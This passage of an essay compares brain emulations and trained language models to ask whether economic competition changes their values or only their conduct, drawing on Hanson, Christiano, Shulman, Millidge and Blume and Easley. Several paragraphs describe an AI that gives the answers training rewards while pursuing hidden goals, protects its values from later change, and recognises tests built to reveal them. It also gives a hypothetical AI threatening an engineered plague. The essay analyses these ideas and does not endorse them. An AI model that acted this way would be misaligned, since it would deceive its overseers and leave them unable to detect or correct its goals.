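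Copying undermines the argument that ems would need breaks. Hanson estimates, in a passage Alexander quotes, that mental fatigue lowers performance by 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it by 1 per cent a minute, so people should rest for about a tenth of the working day. But a company could copy a rested em, use the copy for an hour, erase it and start again with a fresh one. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who only ever needs one night's sleep. Hanson's points about wandering minds and relationships hold up better, though mainly for ems that live long enough to benefit from what they notice or whom they know.

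Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. An employer might therefore narrow the minds of its spurs without changing the em they were copied from. Human values would survive in the ems that lived on and made later copies, but minds of the kind Alexander fears would do most of the work.

Hanson's forecast depends on ems remaining hard to edit. In his talk he assumes, for simplicity, that they can't be edited, and in his book he allows a limited set of changes that might weaken an interest in art, sex or parenting without removing any major human ability. McCluskey doubts that many sceptics will be convinced by Hanson's reasons for expecting editing to stay difficult. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander argues that companies would keep trying, because an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing could take over an industry. Researchers who charged 5 per cent of its wages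 would then collect that share of the industry's wages until someone made a better edit. Hanson expects poverty to make ems more like farmers, but it would also strengthen the incentive to redesign them, because a small saving in hardware is worth a lot when hardware takes nearly all of an em's income.

### What a trained model lacks

Employers editing an em would start with a mind that already had human drives, which a trained model never had. In *An Interview with Scott Alexander*, Alexander compares language models to "undifferentiated cerebral cortex", cut off from the brain's more specific structures. On one theory of the brain, the cortex predicts what the senses will report next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that text alone might not supply whatever makes people fear losing a job or feel ashamed in front of neighbours.

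| | Brain emulation | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from people | One person's brain, including drives, memories and habits | Patterns in the writing of a great many people |
| What its income pays for | Its hardware, speed and leisure, if it keeps its wages | Whatever its owner chooses |
| What copying preserves | Everything the original remembers and can do | The weights, plus any instructions or notes that someone copies with them |
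| Who sets its aims | The original person's upbringing and later experience, with employers choosing whom to copy | The developer, and then customers through their prompts |

The difference in income matters most for farmer values. When an em's wage falls, it has to work longer or run more slowly, and it can resent this or find comfort in religion. When the price of a model's work falls, its owner earns less and the model answers questions as before. An experimenter can give a model an account to protect, as several did in the scarcity studies, but the model's response depends on what it learned from text and training. If Caplan is right and ems become slaves, their income will also go to their owners, but they would still have human minds and could be frightened or exhausted.

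By Heylighen's standard, an em is a mixed case. Like a language model, it wouldn't have to rebuild its own body to stay alive. But its drives would come from ancestors who did, and copying would preserve those drives after the need had gone.

Copying also has different social effects. Hanson expects ems to trust other members of their clan more than people trust their families, because the copies share a past and understand how the others think. Identical weights don't seem to make copies of a language model loyal to one another. The agents in Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment were copies of one model and almost never helped one another, though they may not have known that they were copies. The company that owns a model does for its copies what a clan does for ems, such as borrowing money and defending a reputation.

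Employers who wanted a certain kind of emulation would have to find a person with the right traits, at least until they learned to edit minds well. Even with 8 billion people to choose from, they would be limited to combinations of traits that occur in humans. Developers can train for combinations that may not occur in anyone, such as great skill at negotiation and complete indifference to who gets the credit. An era-based forecast relies on human traits occurring in familiar combinations, so it has less basis when developers can separate those traits.

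### Hanson on digital minds in general

Hanson has since extended his argument from ems to every kind of digital mind. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that AI systems might not escape the drift that he thinks is making human norms less useful for survival. Minds made in our image would also get their main norms and values from their culture, and their cultures could drift too.

He does expect selection to be much stronger. If companies can make digital minds faster than the economy grows, and regulators allow it, wages will fall to subsistence, and cultures with harmful norms could succumb to poverty, disease and war, as they did a few centuries ago. He is less sure whether there would be enough variety for selection to work on. Cheaper travel and communication would push digital minds toward a single world culture, but different groups might handle the change from human to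 digital workers differently. If digital minds inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for activists, he expects norms within a culture to drift at about the natural rate of human cultures, allowing for a faster pace of life.

All of this applies better to ems than to trained models. Ems would inherit that mixture from the people they were copied from, while a model's reluctance depends on its training. Poverty among models would hurt the companies that own them. Disease seems unlikely to threaten either, since Hanson argued in the book that well-designed computers can be secure against it, and a reader of the later post made a similar point. War could still destroy the data centres that both depend on.

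Selection among cultures also requires groups that stay different and pass their differences on. Evidence from Moltbook shows little sign of such groups among today's agents, and a developer that trains every model to the same specification also removes variety.

Hanson thinks that fear of AI may lead people to control digital minds so tightly that the minds can't form cultures with their own norms, and he counts the resulting drift as a neglected cost of work on AI safety. He would rather let digital minds' values change about as much as human values would have changed without them. Trained models are already under similar control, since developers choose their norms. The cultural selection he predicts can't operate among them unless developers loosen that control.

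### Which kind of mind comes first

No one has yet emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this goal, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They don't discuss whether an emulation would preserve a person's personality, which is the most important thing to know when forecasting the values of emulations.

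Some scientists doubt that engineers can emulate a brain in the foreseeable future. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, argues that evolution had no reason to keep the brain's information processing separate from its chemistry, the way engineers do in a computer, so an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how brains develop and change. Hanson answers that brain scientists find familiar design principles in the brain. If Jones is right, an early emulation might reproduce a person's existing habits but fail to learn as that person would. Its values would then respond even less to a new economy than an ordinary adult's do.

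Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive before human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they usually said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected in his review that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent. They made cars without copying muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. Trained models already write software and answer customers, so it now looks much more likely that human-level AI will come before ems.

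In Hanson's account, ems' wages fall until they roughly cover the cost of their hardware. If a trained model could do the same work on cheaper hardware, the price of the work would fall below an em's subsistence wage, and employers would have no reason to copy an em for that job. Ems might find work only where customers specifically wanted a human mind, and those customers would probably not want a docile or heavily edited one.

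### What each kind of mind would inherit from the eras

The era-based forecast has a real basis for an em that keeps its wages and whose mind nobody has edited. But even in these copied human minds, a new economy would bring back only some farming values. The safest predictions are long hours and acceptance of rank, because employers would select for both and poverty would encourage them. Religion is less certain, because Hanson infers it partly from a correlation with productivity among people today, which might not hold for workers who have no illness or old age to fear. Farming's rules about sex and marriage are the least likely to return. Hanson expects ems' attitudes to sex to stay close to those of foragers, since ems don't reproduce sexually.

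Trained models may share two of those traits, deference and steady work, because customers pay for both. They have no taste for leisure, so they don't need religion or shame to make them work, and honour would be worth training into them only if a buyer wanted it. Whether they favour sharing or hierarchy with one another depends on their developers and, as the donor game suggested, on which model they run on.

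Ems and models would also react differently if their work became more valuable. Suppose governments limited copying and the price of digital work rose tenfold. Ems could afford to work shorter hours, and on Hanson's account they would begin to drift toward forager attitudes, as people in rich countries did. The owners of trained models would earn more, but the models would behave as before until their developers had a reason to retrain them.

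## Whether competition changes values or only conduct

Today's models don't plan around what their work earns. An AI system that planned this way could do whatever competition rewarded, for as long as it had to, and still want something else, which few people ever manage.

Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which an agent holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it pursues only as a means. Thrift is a terminal value for someone who admires it in itself and an instrumental value for someone saving to buy a boat. Hanson and Morris both describe changes in what people thought right, so their accounts concern terminal values. If an AI system could meet every demand of its economy for instrumental reasons, the economy would govern its conduct without changing its terminal values. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect that the link between economy and values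 in humans will not hold for AI systems.

### An agent that can wait

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argues that selection shapes human values because of two limitations. First, people, like other animals, seldom reason backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives and habits with mostly local aims, so selection favoured people whose drives happened to lead them to have more children. Second, people can't reliably pass on their values, since children form their own whatever their parents wanted. Organisations have a similar problem. A foundation meant to outlive its founder has to hire staff, who gradually shift its values toward those of the people available for hire.

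A planning machine might have neither limitation. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need to acquire and defend resources, so Christiano expects them to behave in much the same way at first. Selection can't favour one over the other while they do the same things equally well.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, worked through an extreme case in which two civilisations begin to colonise empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into places where people lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, so they use no resources on happiness. The Eudaimonians can travel almost as fast if they wait until they reach the most distant galaxies within their range before they start making people happy. Their probes only need to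 carry an extra instruction to do so, which Shulman suggests might add a billionth to a probe's stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and accidents such as meteorite strikes would matter far more.

Even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide an endless race. Shulman replies that the universe is expanding, so colonists can reach only a limited number of galaxies. He also expects the instruction to survive the journey, because computers can compare spare copies of their data and correct errors.

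Christiano later proposed a more general version, the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where one can prove that the second player in some games has no winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Applied to AI, the assumption is that whatever plan a system with alien goals uses to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could follow an analogous plan and gain about as much. The humans would aim for flexible influence, such as money, which they could later spend on whatever they decided they wanted.

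Christiano takes an argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor in which such AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans split into 99 groups, and each copies the AI systems' plan. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems do, so humans keep 99 per cent of the influence on average. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he treats it as a reasonable default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

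If the assumption holds, an observer can learn very little about an agent's terminal values from its success. An AI system that saves, invests and keeps its contracts may value thrift and honesty, or it may have some other goal that no one has thought to ask about.

### Foresight, property and costly values

The argument needs agents that plan far ahead, property that rivals can't take, and values that don't get in the way of competing.

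One reader of Shulman's argument, apparently Hanson, replied that waiting until the race is over takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Engineers do have options that parents lack, but they may not know how to use them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could make a small model favour later rewards, but its choices between rewards were not coherent.

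It also matters whether economic pressure comes before or after an agent learns to plan. An agent that already plans can give the answers that training rewards in order to serve its own goals. It earns the same reward as an agent that gives them sincerely, so reward alone does not favor either. But a model begins training without any such plan, so economic pressure that affects its weights early could help shape what it wants. Once the model could plan ahead, it would protect whatever values that pressure had produced.

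Secure property is harder to assume on Earth, where people live close together, than between the stars. When readers worried that attackers might seize the Eudaimonians' colonies, Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large and that a colony could use up its resources quickly instead of hoarding them. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI system that wants only paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague. Humans can't copy the threat because the plague wouldn't harm the AI system. In another, agents with 1 per cent of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority would gain nothing by making the same threat. A small group that could kill everyone else would end up with all the influence, regardless of strategy-stealing.

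An AI system that pursues whatever a person wants has a further weakness, because a rival can persuade that person to want something else without defeating the system or harming the person. It may also be easier to persuade people of some ideas than others. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easy to convince people that they should make the universe as complex as possible, but hard to convince them of anything subtler. People who held a subtler view couldn't copy the strategy of winning others over by persuasion.

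Values can also slow an agent down. If AI systems hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and devote all of it to influencing the future, while humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI systems account for 1 part in 10.9 of the total effort, or about 9 per cent. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, and a majority might recover part of its loss by taxing savers. But the example shows that caring about the present reduces people's influence over the future.

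The argument is weaker for values about conduct itself. An agent that wants a universe full of happy people can lie along the way and still get what it wants, but an agent that values honesty loses some of what it values by lying, even if it becomes honest afterwards. If lying helps agents compete, the agent that values honesty has to give up either some success or some honesty.

Most of the values Hanson and Morris describe concern conduct, such as how to treat a king or a wife, how hard to work and when violence is acceptable. Developers also train their models mostly in conduct. Foresight therefore protects an AI system's distant goals much better than it protects the kind of values era-based forecasts concern.

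### Competition without an end

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and compete for a living. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to standard programs that do it better, until what remains is efficient but no longer conscious. In another, they stay conscious but have time only for work. Humour, love, games, art and dancing disappear because they no longer help anyone succeed. Bostrom calls agents that keep up such activities eudaemonic. He thinks that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could save them, by changing what it takes to flourish.

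Shulman's Eudaimonians could escape this fate by postponing happiness. Whether an AI system in an ordinary economy could do the same depends partly on whether its competition ever ends. If it reinvests everything at 5 per cent a year, it will have about 130 times as much after a century, and the case for waiting another year will look just as strong as at the start. A rival that never stops to enjoy anything will also keep growing faster than one that does. The Eudaimonians can stop when they run out of galaxies, but a trading firm has no similar point at which it runs out of customers.

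If the agent waited forever, its terminal value would never affect what it did, so there would be little reason to call it a value. An outside observer could not then tell Bostrom's working minds from Shulman's waiting minds.

### Competition that leads to cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that competition may be less harmful to values than it seems. Human values themselves came out of fierce competition. Plankton also compete intensely, in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has wiped out the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

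Millidge thinks that much of what people admire helped them cooperate. A group that works together usually beats individuals who don't, but only if it can deal with cheats. People can't calculate in every case whether stealing will benefit them, so they teach each other not to steal, and later generations refine such rules into ideas like justice and duty. He expects a society of AI systems might arrive at similar rules for similar reasons. Language models also have a head start, because the writing they learned from is full of these ideas.

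Patience alone can make cooperation worthwhile, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose two agents earn 3 each in any round where both cooperate and 1 each where both betray. An agent that betrays a cooperating partner earns 5, but the partner never cooperates again. If an agent counts the next round as worth δ times the present one, steady cooperation is worth

3/(1 − δ),

and betrayal is worth

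5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is better whenever δ, which combines the agent's patience with the chance that the two will meet again, is above 0.5. An agent that discounts by 2 per cent a round and is 90 per cent sure of another meeting has a δ of about 0.88, so it cooperates. If the chance of another meeting drops to 40 per cent, δ falls to about 0.39 and the same agent betrays its partner, though its values haven't changed. An agent that valued loyalty for its own sake would have cooperated both times, so an experimenter could look for that value by making another meeting unlikely.

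One reader of the talk wrote that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will drop its allies as soon as it stops benefiting, and that such cooperation isn't friendship, even if it looks friendly. Another pointed out that companies also keep agreements and guard their reputations, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Cooperation among AI systems might also leave people out, much as cooperation among people has usually done little for other animals.

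Millidge lists several conditions under which human-like values might not appear. One AI system might become stronger than all the others combined and not need partners. AI systems might read one another's internal states so well that trust became pointless, or merge instead of trading. They might also have enough computing power to work out every case individually, without needing a general rule against stealing. He thinks such a society would still have cooperation and something recognisable as civilisation, but would lack values in the moral philosopher's sense. He therefore makes a good case that competition can produce cooperative conduct, but a weaker case that it produces values, because the systems best able to compete may also need rules least.

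### Drift without machines

Millidge thinks agents under little competitive pressure drift, mostly toward things nobody would want, rather than flourish. Hanson has the same worry about modern people, and he uses it to argue against those who fear AI in particular. In the debate Lantz retells, Grace asks whether human values have really changed that much, and Hanson lists gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology. He expects such changes to continue even without AI, and asks whether AI would only speed them up or would change their character.

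In a series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Hanson as accusing people who worry about AI of treating it as alien and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. On Carlsmith's reconstruction, the worriers think AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have goals that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. If Hanson is right about the facts, and human values would drift even without AI until our descendants seemed as strange to us as a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, the world they made might be worthless from our point of view.

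This would not make strange AI values any better, and someone who minded them would have reason to mind the human drift as well. The comparison also assumes that human drift has no limits, though human biology probably sets some, since foragers, farmers and clerks have all wanted food, company and the good opinion of others. An AI system need not have those desires. Christiano is fairly relaxed about ordinary change between generations, because each generation owes its values to earlier ones that gave way, and he thinks later people may well be wiser. He is less sure about changes that technology might bring, such as genetic engineering that altered what people want.

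If Hanson is right that human values are already drifting away from what would help people succeed, then human values no longer reliably follow the economy, and an AI system whose values also failed to follow it would differ less from people in that respect.

### Wealth in place of descendants

Competition can change which values have influence even when no agent reproduces, because it can shift wealth toward agents with particular values. Economists study this as the market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets gradually shift wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, so that prices come to reflect their views. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that when traders can insure against every possible event, patience and beliefs alone determine who keeps any wealth in the long run.

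In a simple case from Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), each trader has a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year counts compared with this year. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year and invests the rest. If two traders have equally accurate beliefs, their investments earn the same return, so the ratio of their wealth changes only if they save different fractions.

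Suppose one trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and the other 0.95, and they start with equal wealth. After t years, the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the other's is

(0.98/0.95)^t.

After 100 years the patient trader has about 22.4 times as much wealth as the impatient one, or about 96 per cent of the total. It spends 2 per cent of its wealth a year while the impatient trader spends 5 per cent, so it spends less for the first 29 years. By the end of the century it is spending about nine times as much.

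Neither trader's discount factor has changed, but the wealth-weighted average of the two has risen from 0.965 to about 0.979. In the Price equation, all of that change is selection and none of it is transmission. An economy can therefore become more patient without any agent in it becoming more patient.

Mistaken beliefs cost a trader wealth too. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index,

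log β − I,

where I measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. For outcomes with true probabilities p and believed probabilities q, I is the sum of p log(p/q) over all the outcomes. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's ends up consuming almost nothing. Suppose that every year the traders bet on a fair coin, and that the impatient trader knows it is fair. If the patient trader thinks the chance of heads is 60 per cent, I is about 0.020 and it still wins in the long run, with an index of −0.041 against −0.051. If it thinks the chance is 65 per cent, I is about 0.047, its index falls to −0.067, and it eventually loses nearly everything.

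The index doesn't depend on what a trader wants the money for or, in this setting, on its attitude to risk. The model has only one good, so it doesn't represent the difference between a trader who builds cathedrals and one who buys cigars, but nothing in it suggests that they would fare differently if they were equally patient and accurate. That supports Christiano's side of the argument. However, patience is itself a preference, and the market does select for it. Christiano reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He expects that in a thousand years the most influential people will be those who care today about what happens in a thousand years, while preferences about one's own near future will lose their influence.

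The result depends on strong assumptions. Blume and Easley assume that traders can buy a contract on every possible outcome and that everyone keeps every promise. Each trader receives an income forever, so an impatient trader ends up poor only because it has promised nearly all of its future income to more patient traders. Bankruptcy law would normally release a person from such a debt. The result also assumes that total income stays within limits or grows slowly. It may fail if income grows too fast, so applying it to an economy that doubles every month, as Hanson imagines for ems, would be risky.

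When some contracts are missing, the hypothesis can fail altogether. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a trader who is too optimistic saves too much and comes to dominate the market as a result. So even a market of careful investors need not select for good judgement.

### Who owns the wealth

The survival index applies to whoever decides how much to save and how to invest the savings. Under ordinary property law, AI systems own nothing. When a company's trading agent makes a profit, the company keeps the money, decides how much of it to reinvest, and can replace the agent. So the market would select among owners. Patient owners would come to control more AI systems, whatever dispositions those systems had, and an agent whose owner wanted quick returns would have to pursue them.

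An agent can control money that it doesn't own, though. If it holds the password to a digital-currency account and the owner has lost interest, the account will grow or shrink according to the agent's choices. A company could also leave all its decisions to an AI system while a few people remained its legal directors. The more common such arrangements became, the more the index would apply to the AI systems themselves.

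Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated that language models discount delayed rewards less steeply than people do. If AI agents invested that way and forecast as accurately as people, wealth would slowly move from people's accounts to the agents'. But the estimate comes from hypothetical choices, and nobody has shown that models would be as patient over decades with money they controlled.

### When conduct, values, both or neither would fit the economy

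An economy would shape AI conduct but not AI values if the systems could meet its demands without wanting to. This happened in the arithmetic market, where the agents were very simple and the silent calculators were only following prompts. A far-sighted agent with secure resources could do the same deliberately, provided that its values concerned distant outcomes and could be postponed with little loss. Neither agent's behaviour would reveal its values while the incentives stayed the same. Testing for them would require deleting the prompt or letting the agent believe that cooperation no longer benefited it, and a capable agent might recognise the second test.

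Both values and conduct would come to fit the economy if economic pressure shaped the weights before the system could plan around it, and lasted through many rounds of training. This is more likely for values about conduct, such as honesty or deference, because an agent can't wait until it is rich to act on them. The values of the AI population as a whole could also shift without any change in individual agents, if AI systems held wealth and the patient ones gradually came to own most of it.

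A disposition can also fit the economy while conduct doesn't, at least briefly. GPT-4o had this mismatch for about a day in April 2025, after OpenAI changed its system prompt to curb the flattery. A law against flattery could have a similar effect for longer if developers obeyed it by adding instructions instead of retraining. The mismatch would probably not last, since a company that has to suppress a tendency in every conversation has a reason to train it out.

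Competition would change neither the values nor the conduct of an AI system if whoever ran it had the money or power to ignore competitors. A government could run one assistant for a whole country, train every version to the same written standard and forbid rivals, which might lock in its values. Farmers could be using an assistant built for office workers, and a generation later, after most of them had left farming, it would still have the same manner and opinions.
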